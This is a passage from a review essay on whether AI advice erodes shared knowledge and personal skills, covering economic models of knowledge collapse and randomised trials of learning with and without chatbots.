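If people kept adding 0.25 in every period, the stock of general knowledge would settle at about 1.46 rather than fall to zero. A smaller stock needs less upkeep because there is less in it to go out of date. General knowledge would collapse only if effort kept falling as the stock shrank, and fell faster than the need for upkeep.

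### When collapse is possible

Effort falls as the stock shrinks, because context-specific knowledge is then worth less, and $\alpha$ determines how far it falls. When the stock is already very small, halving it reduces the necessary upkeep to about a quarter of its previous level. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, effort falls to half its previous level, which is more than enough to maintain the stock, so the stock recovers. If $\alpha$ is 1.2, effort falls to about 18%, which is too little, so the stock shrinks again. The threshold between these outcomes is $\alpha = 1.25$.

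In the model, the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%, equals $1/(\alpha - 1)$, so an exponent below 1.25 is the same as an elasticity above 4. In that range, a community whose stock of shared knowledge falls below a tipping point loses all of it. More accurate AI advice raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy the community loses its knowledge however large the stock is.

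Solving the model's equations for two invented communities shows how much the results depend on elasticity. Both communities have a knowledge stock of 3.3 before AI arrives and a drift variance of 0.1. A 10% fall in the reward for effort cuts effort by about 41% in the first community, where $\alpha$ is 1.2, and by 10% in the second, where $\alpha$ is 2. The second column gives the chance of being right about one's own situation without any effort.

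| Precision of AI advice | Chance of being right without effort | Long-run stock, $\alpha = 1.2$ | Long-run stock, $\alpha = 2$ | Average payoff, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 68% | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 73% | 1.5 | 3.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 0 | 3.0 | 0.70 |
| 1.5 | 89% | 0 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 95% | 0 | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 97% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 |

In the first community, the stock collapses abruptly as the advice improves. It is still 1.5 when the advice has a precision of 0.2, but it falls to zero with the slightly better advice in the next row. The tipping point, below which the stock vanishes, also rises from about 0.02 without AI to about 0.15 with advice of precision 0.2.

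People seem unlikely to give up learning altogether because a chatbot raised their chances from 68% to 75%. Nobody has measured the elasticity of learning effort. Economists mostly find that working hours respond to pay with an elasticity well below 1, though learning may be different. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, say the model's results depend on this unmeasured elasticity. They expect it to vary, because licensing, liability and professional pride keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine could answer for them.

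The limit of 4 also depends on how closely private and public learning are linked. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let the contribution to general knowledge fall faster or more slowly than effort. If halving effort cuts the contribution to a quarter, an elasticity above 2 is enough for collapse. If people contribute nearly as much while working less, collapse requires a far higher elasticity.

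### Why better advice can leave people worse off

The second community never collapses, but its average payoff rises from 0.66 to about 0.75 as the advice improves, then falls, and by the last row it is lower than it was without AI. Each person does better by using the advice than by ignoring it, but because everyone puts in less effort, the next generation has less general knowledge.

The payoff rises at first because the early improvements in advice are the most useful. The improvement from 68% to 89% is large, and people still do enough work to keep the stock at 2.0. The later improvement from 95% to 97% adds little, and by then the stock is so low that each further loss does more damage. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on what people know beforehand, this pattern holds whether or not effort is elastic. In both cases, as advice approaches perfection, people lose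 their private motive for effort and welfare falls towards zero.

Kallel and El Louadi suggest that with inelastic effort, the best accuracy is at or near the highest that technology allows. That follows from their simplified sketch, in which accuracy has a fixed maximum, but not from the original model. Their sketch also makes AI advice less reliable as general knowledge declines, whereas in the original equations the advice stays just as accurate even as the stock of that knowledge vanishes. If AI advice got worse over time in fields where people had stopped contributing, that would support their version more than the original.

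### Pooling knowledge and limiting accuracy

In the original model, better pooling of what people learn, through forums, professional networks or search engines, always helps. When more people share their findings, the same individual effort adds more public precision, and the larger stock of public knowledge makes effort more rewarding. But the protection grows slowly. In very large communities with $\alpha$ at 1.2, having ten times as many people share raises the AI precision the community can withstand by only about 0.9.

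*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a companion model, which shows that the way knowledge is pooled also matters. In it, people repeatedly average the beliefs of those they listen to with the output of an AI system, which trains on everyone's current beliefs. If most people belong to a large group that talks mainly among itself, that group's beliefs already count for too much, and the system spreads them to everybody and then trains on the result. When the system updates too quickly, designers who are unsure how people are connected cannot find training weights that reliably improve learning. Separate systems trained on particular topics or communities do reliably improve it. Pooling can therefore do harm when it recirculates what an AI system has already told people, although it helps when it collects what they have found out independently.

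For the elastic case, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy of limiting the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the policy's two phases. First, a temporary moratorium on agentic AI would make people rely on their own learning until the stock of shared knowledge was safely above the tipping point. Then a permanent cap would hold accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. The moratorium is unnecessary if the stock is already large enough, and the cap is unnecessary if AI is less accurate than the cap would allow.

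This result supports a real moratorium less than it may seem to. Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so losses during any temporary phase do not count, though they would matter to a patient who got deliberately worse advice during that phase. A regulator would also need to know what level of accuracy is best, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

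Kallel and El Louadi add that no company wants to make its product worse, and that countries would struggle to agree on a limit or check that others kept to it. They think regulating particular professions is more feasible, but they prefer to strengthen the pooling of knowledge. Economists usually recommend paying for public benefits that go unrewarded. Paying people to document and share what they learn would address the cause directly, without making the father's advice worse.

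### Context without understanding

The prediction of total collapse depends on the assumption that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a doctor who observes a patient's symptoms but cannot treat them without understanding the disease. The assumption is reasonable for observations like these but less convincing for recommendations. If the chatbot correctly tells the brother to have the tablet moved to the morning, the falls may stop even though he understands nothing about blood pressure.

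If context-specific knowledge had even a little value by itself, general knowledge would not collapse completely. People would still put some effort into acquiring context-specific knowledge when no general knowledge was left, and that effort would begin to rebuild the general stock. General knowledge could still fall very low. But the more general understanding an AI system supplied with its advice, the less its users would suffer from lacking it themselves, at least until they had to judge whether the advice was right.

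### AI that adds to general knowledge

In the baseline model, AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. But in 2026, AI systems proved several long-open theorems, including the Millennium Prize problem mentioned earlier. Kallel and El Louadi cite an older AI system, AlphaFold, whose predictions of protein structures any biologist can use. They also note that AI can help people share what they know, for example by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report.

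Acemoglu and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. In one extension, AI adds a fixed amount of new public precision in each period, which they call synthetic data:

$$\frac{1}{X'} = \frac{1}{X + N + S} + \Sigma^2$$

Here $S$ is the contribution from AI. In the earlier example, the stock fell from 2 to 1.84 when people added only 0.25. If AI adds another 0.25, the stock stays at 2.00. Even if people contributed nothing, AI's 0.25 would sustain a stock of about 1.46. The stock can no longer settle at zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it by discouraging human effort.

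That last result holds because $S$ stays the same while the advice improves. The same general-purpose systems now do both jobs, so a more realistic model would let both improve together. General knowledge might then grow as AI got better, depending on which effect was larger. Acemoglu and colleagues think synthetic data works best where a computer can check the answer, as in games and formal proofs. That includes the theorems but not most of what carers, lawyers and voters need to know. A proof also adds to the knowledge people can use only if some of them understand it, which was the worry behind the Fields Medal winners' statement.

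A second extension lets AI improve the pooling of human knowledge as its advice gets more accurate, so the effective size of the community grows exponentially with accuracy. General knowledge still approaches zero as accuracy increases without limit, unless the growth rate exceeds $1/[2(\alpha - 1)]$. That threshold is 2.5 when $\alpha$ is 1.2 and 0.5 when it is 2. A lower growth rate is therefore enough to prevent the loss where people are slow to give up learning.

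### Experts who keep teaching

The people in the model are identical, live for one period and work only for their own immediate benefit. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that this leaves out older experts. She draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who argues that humans evolved long lives partly because grandmothers helped feed and raise the young. About a third of the adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age, and most remain productive. Robbins thinks senior doctors and engineers play a similar part, passing on general knowledge because they care about their successors or reputations. In her view, a chatbot that answers a novice's question therefore doesn't take away their reason to work.

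These experts have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data. They add some public precision however little the novices contribute, so Robbins is right that the stock cannot fall to zero. But a small group of experts would not sustain much. In the earlier example, a community needed new precision of 0.5 to keep its stock at 2. If novices stopped contributing and experts supplied only a fiftieth of that amount, the stock would settle at about 0.3.

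Experts also have to be trained. A senior doctor can teach because she once worked through difficult cases as a junior. If AI does that work for today's juniors, they may never develop the skill ("never-skilling"), and there would then be fewer such experts in thirty years. Robbins's objection therefore looks stronger for the next decade or two than for the long run. She proposes paid positions in which experienced practitioners check AI output and correct the standards and training material behind it, but these would help only if people could still gain the necessary experience.

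The short lives in the model also cause a problem in the opposite direction. A real doctor can use what she understands about one patient's illness to treat the next, which gives her a private reason to acquire general knowledge that people in the model lack. The model therefore probably overstates how readily people stop learning.

### What would test the model

Acemoglu and colleagues mention falling activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as a sign that AI is already affecting collective knowledge. At most, the decline supports one step in the argument, that people contribute less publicly when they can ask AI privately. Kallel and El Louadi propose measuring that step by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI assistants at different times. Researchers would count public contributions, such as documentation and answers to other people's questions, and separately count the contributors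 who stop entirely.

Even a large drop in contributions would not settle whether AI depletes shared knowledge. People might have moved their discussions to places that researchers cannot see, or used the time they saved to work on harder problems and publish the results. The second possibility would undermine the model's mechanism. The model also concerns changes over generations, so a comparison lasting a year or two could not show whether people and institutions would later adapt.

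### Cheap answers from the middle

An earlier model, in Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), examines the danger of a different kind of collapse, in which people go on learning but all learn the same things. Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people choose whether to pay full price for a sample from the whole distribution, pay less for an AI-generated sample from the middle, or do nothing. The model builds the public's picture of the truth from the latest 100 samples.

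People in this simulation can partly protect themselves. Their reward depends on how far a sample moves public knowledge towards the truth, so rare ideas become more valuable as others neglect them. People who notice this quickly enough will pay extra for those ideas. Peterson asks when that incentive is strong enough to offset the lower price of AI.

He measures the gap between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, where they match, to 1, where they have nothing in common. After nine generations, the gap was 0.09 when AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when they were half price. Turnover between generations greatly increased the narrowing, because each new generation took the existing range of public knowledge to be all there was. Without turnover, the tails became thinner but the narrowing did not get worse over time.

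These numbers depend heavily on how narrow the AI is. In Peterson's standard case, the AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the middle, which is over two fifths of the distribution. When it left out only what lay beyond two standard deviations, the effect was minimal. Peterson chose these limits rather than estimating them from real systems. His model shows that AI that is both cheap and narrow can do harm, but whether chatbots are that narrow still has to be measured.

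The two models also imply conflicting policies. An AI system that covered rare ideas as well as common ones would solve most of Peterson's problem. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, better personal advice makes people stop learning, and the remedy is to add noise to that advice. Noisy advice would not bring back the rare ideas lost in Peterson's model. The models also differ on pooling. In Peterson's simulation, the public gives every sample equal weight, and the AI-generated ones pull the shared picture towards the middle.

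Other models also include effects on AI itself. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) describes an archive that people and AI systems both write to and learn from. In simulations, the archive kept growing in size and quality when AI wrote a moderate share of it and people combined AI answers with their own study. When AI wrote most of it, or people relied mainly on AI answers, human skill collapsed, then the archive deteriorated, and eventually the AI did too. Stricter rules on what could enter the archive prevented most of these collapses.

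*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which people choose to work unaided, use AI or do nothing. Model collapse is the degradation of AI systems that train on AI output. When it is strong and people have little incentive to do the work themselves, as with routine software documentation, everyone in the model ends up either using AI or contributing nothing.

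### Changes in people's own abilities

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people stop learning because the benefit no longer justifies the effort, and they would start again if it did. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) instead let AI change a person's abilities. They model one person's fluid intelligence, which is reasoning about new problems, and crystallised intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill. Each supports the other. In their illustrative case without AI, fluid intelligence falls from 100 to 88 between the ages of 20 and 60, while crystallised intelligence rises from 100 to 105.

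AI can strengthen or weaken each part of this system. Suppose it weakens reasoning (fluid intelligence) but helps people turn their reasoning into lasting knowledge (crystallised intelligence), as a good tutor might. If the benefit is proportionally smaller than the harm, both abilities end up lower than they would without AI. If the benefit is between 1 and about 1.9 times the harm, knowledge rises but reasoning still falls. Above that, the extra knowledge supports reasoning enough that both rise. In one example with the harm set at 0.5, a benefit of 0.7 lowers reasoning by 2.1 points and raises knowledge by 3.4, while a benefit of 1.2 raises reasoning by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2.

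With other settings, the stable state disappears, or the two abilities rise and fall in a cycle lasting about 31 years. During that cycle, fluid intelligence ranges from roughly 9 to 43 on a scale where 100 is average, which seems too low for any working adult. Jolakoski and colleagues present the cycle as a structural possibility.

The size and direction of AI's effects in the model are assumptions rather than estimates from data, because nobody has followed people's abilities through many years of AI use. The model therefore cannot show whether AI weakens thinking. It also includes a direct effect of AI on fluid reasoning, although Cash and colleagues doubt that offloading does much to such basic abilities. The model can still help researchers identify what they would need to measure, above all whether people who work with AI still turn their own reasoning into lasting knowledge.

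## Trials that remove the AI and test what people can do alone

In several randomised trials, people who had worked with AI scored lower on a test after it was removed than people who had worked without it throughout. The reasons are harder to establish, but they matter because failing to learn a skill is worse than being briefly disrupted by losing access to a chatbot.

### Fractions and reading with GPT-5

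*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 up to three-step calculations. A randomly chosen 191 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The window then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three alone. The instructions had mentioned that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

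Participants earned a flat $2.60, knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, and could skip any problem. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability. That claim seems too strong for fractions, because someone who has forgotten the method has nothing useful to type.

The table gives the results for the unaided problems in all three experiments. A positive $d$ means that the control group solved more.

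| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, AI group | Solved, control | $d$ | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 307 | 57% | 73% | 0.42 | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 0.19 | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 0.42 | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To drop people who could not do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but such people in the AI group could pass by copying answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 41 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. If the two groups were alike at the start, about 42 of the people kept in the AI group would have been excluded had they been in the control group. If none of those 42 could solve any test problems,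 the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 74%, and the exclusions would explain the whole gap. That case is extreme, but the uneven exclusions make the first experiment weak evidence of harm.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 667 new participants three easy problems to do alone before anyone had AI, and dropped those who solved none. Together with the attention check, this removed 41 people from each group. The control group also got a side panel of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did, so that everyone's screen changed. The gap between the groups shrank from 16 percentage points to 6, or about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The 95% interval for $d$ runs from 0.03 to 0.36. Among people who had solved all three screening problems, the control group still led, by 85% to 78%.

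The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Its interval, from −0.07 to 0.26, includes both zero and an effect similar to the one in the first experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that the average hid an effect because people used the AI in such different ways. That may be right, but the evidence for the claim about persistence still comes only from the flawed first experiment and the reading experiment.

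In the reading experiment, 201 people answered questions about pairs of short texts. One group had AI for the first five questions, while the control group had a panel of reading tips. Both groups then answered three questions without either aid. The AI group both solved fewer of these and skipped more, and the results held when Liu and colleagues removed that group's two lowest scorers to equalise the group sizes.

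Two details may have favoured the control groups. One of the three fraction problems in the test had already appeared during practice, when the control group had to work on it without a chatbot to copy from. In the second experiment, the instructions strongly encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but gave the AI group no such advice. That difference alone could account for some of the six-point gap.

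### People who asked for answers

After the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. Those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the 12% who said they never used the AI solved 89%. Because participants chose how to use the chatbot, these differences don't establish that asking for answers worsened performance or that asking for hints is safe.

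However, participants chose whether to ask for answers. Those who did may have cared less about the task from the start and so would have done worse on the test anyway. The groups had similar scores on the three screening problems, but those were too few and too easy to reveal much about motivation. The people who ignored the chatbot practised without help, much as the control group did, yet they scored 12 points higher. The AI can hardly have caused that lead, so they were probably keener or better at fractions in ways the screening missed.

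The random assignment does allow a rougher estimate. If access to the chatbot harmed only the people who asked it for answers, the six-point gap across the whole group would mean they lost about ten points, slightly less than the 12 points by which they trailed the control group.

Researchers could learn more by randomly varying how tempting it is to ask for help. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) did this with logic puzzles, making help cheap for some participants and expensive for others. Those with cheap help asked for more of it. When later working alone, participants who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, so, as with the answer-seekers and hint-seekers, the two groups may already have differed. Comparing everyone who was offered cheap help with everyone who was offered expensive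 help would avoid this problem.

### Programmers learning a new library

The fraction problems tested a skill that most adults already have, but Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people learning something new. They gave 52 software engineers two tasks using Trio, a package of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None of the engineers had used Trio before. Everyone had written instructions and web search. Half also had an assistant, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model, that could write the complete solution. Shen and Tamkin told everyone to work as fast as they could, with a limit of 35 minutes, then quizzed them without AI.

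The AI group scored 4.15 points lower than the control group on the 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports 17%. The effect size was 0.74, but with only 26 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. The AI group averaged about 23 minutes and the control group 25, too small a difference to establish that AI saved time. However, everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four people without it ran out of time on the second.

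None of the engineers knew Trio beforehand, so the trial is evidence about never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) rather than losing one. The typical engineer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, while the typical AI user ran into one. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned by fixing its own mistakes. This is plausible, but their original plan for the study didn't include breaking down the scores by question type.

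The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked. Four people had the AI write everything. They finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Another four kept asking it to check or repair their code, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven asked only about concepts, took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about the same as the control group. Two people who had the AI write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86%. These engineers chose their own approach, as did the people who asked for hints about fractions, and groups of two or four are too small to support a general rule.

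Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping their control group from using AI. In their first pilot study, 35% of the group used it anyway, and in the second about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could record screens. Liu and colleagues only asked people not to use other tools. If some of their control group used a chatbot during practice, the measured gap may be too small. Cheating on the test itself could have made the gap look larger or smaller.

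Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions many readers' conclusion that the paper proves AI makes people "slower and dumber". The paper doesn't prove this, because the AI users were no slower and a quiz on one library doesn't test general ability. The information scientist Kevin Crowston draws a narrower conclusion in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* He thinks people can use AI to perform well without developing the skills themselves, which worries him most for students and people early in their careers.

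### A surprise test after 45 days

In *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, Barcaui tested what students remembered after 45 days, rather than straight after the task. In late 2024, 120 business students at a university in Rio de Janeiro had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in AI. Half, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT however they liked. The others could use course notes, the library and ordinary search engines, but no chatbots. In January, 85 of the students took a surprise 20-question test. The ChatGPT group averaged 57.5% and the others 68.5%, an effect size of 0.68 with an interval from 0.24 to 1.12.

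The ChatGPT group had also studied for much less time, 3.2 hours against 5.8 by the students' own estimates. When Barcaui adjusted for study time, the gap fell from 1.1 points out of ten to 0.65. The adjustment is not very reliable, because the two groups' hours barely overlapped and the students chose how long to study. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Given the averages and spreads in the paper, the difference in study time should be about 11 times its standard error, but the paper reports 4.9.

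Even if ChatGPT caused the whole 11-point gap, a student with four other courses might reasonably accept the lower score to save two and a half hours if she won't need the material again.

The trial can't support Barcaui's conclusion that the ChatGPT group forgot faster, because nobody took a test right after studying. The paper's forgetting curves start both groups at 100%, but the ChatGPT users may have learned less and then forgotten at the normal rate. Each student prepared one topic, but the test covered all of them, so the scores may partly reflect what students picked up from their classmates' talks rather than their own preparation. Also, nobody checked whether the control group avoided chatbots.

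### Four explanations for a lower score

People might do worse after using AI because they have had less practice. The control group in the second fractions experiment had just worked through 11 problems by hand before the test, so the AI group might have known the method equally well but been rusty. Alternatively, the control group might have learned something that the AI group never did. People might also be less willing to try problems they could solve with effort. Finally, losing the tool might itself be disruptive. A driver whose satnav dies halfway round a roundabout may miss an exit that she would have found easily if she had used a map from the start.

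These explanations don't fit the three trials equally well. Less learning is the most natural explanation for the engineers, who were new to Trio. It also fits Barcaui's students, since any disruption from losing ChatGPT would have passed long before the test. It fits the reading experiment less well, because five multiple-choice questions may teach an adult the format of a test but will hardly improve their reading. The 13-point gap there suggests disruption or less effort.

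Liu and colleagues emphasise willingness, suggesting that once people have seen AI finish a problem in seconds, doing one by hand feels more tiresome, and that people who never struggle alone don't find out what they are capable of. They measured neither process, but their results allow a partial check because they counted skipped problems as wrong. Of the problems people attempted, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 82% in the first fractions experiment, 79% and 83% in the second, and 83% and 90% in reading. Leaving out the skipped problems shrinks each gap by a third or more. Much of the gap remains, although some people may have typed an answer without trying hard.

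Incentives probably matter too. Liu and colleagues paid participants a flat fee, as did Shen and Tamkin, and Barcaui's students knew that taking part would not affect their grades. People sitting an exam or trying to keep a job have more reason to persist once the chatbot is gone.

One trial could largely distinguish between the four explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then pay a random half of each group for every correct answer and the rest a flat fee. Everyone would take a long unaided test straight away and another a week later. The table shows what each explanation predicts for the gap between those who practised with AI and those who did not.

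| Explanation | If correct answers earn money | Over the course of the first test | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less practice | Changes little | Narrows as the AI group warms up | Mostly gone, as both groups are now rusty |
| Less learning | Changes little | Mostly remains | Mostly remains |
| Less willingness to try | Narrows | Remains, or widens as people tire | Remains only if reluctance has become a habit |
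| Disruption | Changes little | Closes within a few problems | Gone |

Having less practice and being disrupted by the loss of the chatbot could affect test results in similar ways, so the trial would need another group to distinguish them. This group would do all the fractions by hand but use a chatbot for an unrelated task in between, and lose it just before the test. If they did badly on the first few problems despite their full practice, losing the chatbot would be the likely cause.

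*Exploratory Responsiveness and Adaptive Rigidity under AI-Assisted Optimization* (2026) proposes another way to hold disruption constant. Some participants would get AI suggestions from the start, some only after a delay, and some not at all. All of them would then work on several new problems alone. Both groups that had AI would lose it at the same moment, so disruption should not make one do worse than the other. The number of unaided problems it takes for a difference to fade would show how long the effect lasts. A simpler precaution is to tell participants before they practise that the test will be unaided. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes a fractions experiment from August 2026, much like that of Liu and colleagues, that took this precaution. The warning removes the surprise and gives people a reason to learn while they have help.

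### Null results and longer studies

Some experiments have found no loss. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with an AI assistant and 100 played without one. Those with the assistant finished the assisted round holding 27 of the 64 discs, against 22 for the others. When they later played alone, they held 0.25 more discs than the control group, a negligible difference ($d$ = 0.08). The interval for this difference runs from 0.58 fewer discs to 1.09 more. The lower end corresponds to a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations, the size of the loss Liu and colleagues found in their second experiment, so the two results are compatible. A loss as large as the one in the reading experiment looks unlikely for this game.

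*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes a similar result by Wiles and colleagues, who gave management consultants GPT-4 for data-science tasks. The consultants did better while they had it, but afterwards they knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources. They don't seem to have lost any knowledge by using the AI, either.

Liu and colleagues warn that losses could build up over months or years of daily use. Their experiments lasted about a quarter of an hour and tested people immediately, so they provide no evidence on this. People might get steadily worse, or they might learn when not to use the chatbot. *Verification Learning Theory* mentions a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's unaided accuracy at judging new claims fell over four weeks, even though talking to an AI improved their judgements at the time. That study had no comparison group, so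 accuracy may have fallen because the later claims were harder or the participants were getting bored.

Longer randomised trials have mostly measured things other than what people can do without AI. *PAUSE* (2026) cites a four-week trial with 981 people, but reports its results on loneliness and emotional dependence, not ability. Chen and Yu (2025) registered a trial at Renmin University of China, *An Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Use on Cognitive Abilities*, but it would measure performance with AI, because nobody in the AI group takes a test after losing access. They planned to randomly assign 600 people to do a set of cognitive tasks once, with or without a language model, and then fill in surveys. They planned to finish by June 2026, and the registry lists no results.

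Students in a Turkish school trial who practised maths with an unrestricted chatbot did worse in a later exam. The evidence covering the longest period comes from ALEKS, an online maths platform. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of a similar effect in ten years of records of ordinary study on the platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. In supervised placement tests, response times for the two kinds of problem did not diverge, so students had not simply become faster at word problems.

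Rismanchian and colleagues then analyzed 6,698 supervised test answers to questions that the platform had picked at random. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with an interval from 2% to 44%. A student who would once have had a 70% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 64% chance. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, as one would expect if students were using AI to answer.

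This fits with students practising or learning less when they can paste the problem into a chatbot. Surprise at losing the chatbot does not easily explain it. But nobody assigned the students to use AI, and the researchers could not see who used it. The data on supervised answers also begin only in mid-2020, so most of the period before ChatGPT covers the pandemic and its aftermath. If disrupted teaching affected word problems and graph problems differently, the comparison would be biased.

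Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding skills across a population. Usage records show what people do with AI but not whether they get better at doing it alone, while experiments measure that ability only in narrow groups. Fan proposes linking usage records to independent tests, with users' permission, and experimentally varying whether the AI gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the user's work. On a learning platform like ALEKS, researchers could see which students pasted which problems into the AI and test them on those problems a term later.

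## Trials that change how the AI helps

Liu and colleagues could not establish whether hints are safer than answers, because people chose which to ask for. Other researchers have randomly assigned people to receive one or the other.

### Hints and answers in a Turkish high school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran such a trial with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey. In autumn 2023, each class had four 90-minute maths sessions covering about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

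The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. One group had only notes and a textbook. Another also had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, which worked much like ChatGPT. The last group had the same model, but it was instructed to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers also gave this version the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

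*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper behind the article, includes the scores, which are shown here out of 100 and adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Ordinary chat | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Hints only | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

The 17% fall is a loss of 5.4 points, with an interval from about 1 to 10. That is 0.19 standard deviations, the same as in the second fractions experiment. The hint group more than doubled its practice scores but did about as well as the control group on the exam. The interval for that difference runs from 2.9 points lower to 2.1 points higher, so any real gain was probably small.

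Both AI groups lost their chatbot just before the exam. If that loss alone had disrupted students, the hint group should have done worse too, unless they had depended on the chatbot less. But the exam came straight after practice, so the trial can't distinguish a failure to learn from a lack of warm-up.

The ordinary chatbot was also less accurate than the hint version, which had the teachers' solutions. When the researchers asked it for answers, it was right only 51% of the time. But these mistakes don't seem to explain why students who used it did worse. If they did, exam scores should have been lowest on problems whose practice versions the chatbot usually got wrong. Bastani and colleagues found no such pattern for errors of logic, and only a weak sign of one for the rarer errors of arithmetic. The students' messages also suggest copying, since those with the ordinary version most often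 just asked for the answer. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, so students are less likely to learn a wrong method from them, but copying is more likely to give them the right answer.

Practice scores counted towards final grades in this trial, so the marking scheme rewarded students for copying answers. The harm might have been smaller if only the exam had counted.

### Showing learners what they have skipped

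Designers can try to change what people ask of the chatbot instead of restricting it. In the August 2026 fractions experiment, *Designing Against Deskilling*, 704 British adults practised on ten problems and then did six alone. Those with an assistant got guidance by default and a full answer only if they asked for one. After each problem, some of them also saw a short note, written by a language model, about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. A bar showed how much of the work they had done themselves, from "All with you" to "Mostly the assistant".

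People in the groups with this feedback asked for the answer on about 11.5% of problems, compared with 16.5% in the groups without it. About as many people with feedback asked for at least one answer, but after getting one, they asked for the next one too in 56% of cases, compared with 70% for people without feedback.

On the unaided test, people who had seen the feedback solved about 65.5% of the problems, and those with an assistant but no feedback solved 60%. The confidence interval for this improvement just includes zero. The result is statistically significant only because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm. People who had practised without any AI solved 65%, so the feedback at best brought AI users level with them. The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the trial can't show whether any benefit lasts.

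It is also unclear whether the feedback worked by reducing answer-seeking. Among people with the assistant, those who asked for answers on ten percentage points more of the problems had 32% lower odds of solving a test problem. Even if asking for answers caused that whole difference, the five-point fall in asking would explain less than half of the improvement. The rest could be due to chance, or the feedback may have encouraged people to concentrate.

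Some participants earned more points for using less help. A correct answer earned ten points if they worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they asked for an intermediate result, and one if they asked for the full answer. These participants used the assistant less overall, but their test scores did not improve. They may have avoided the assistant altogether to be safe, even though asking for guidance did not reduce their points.

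### Trials in which AI tutoring raised later scores

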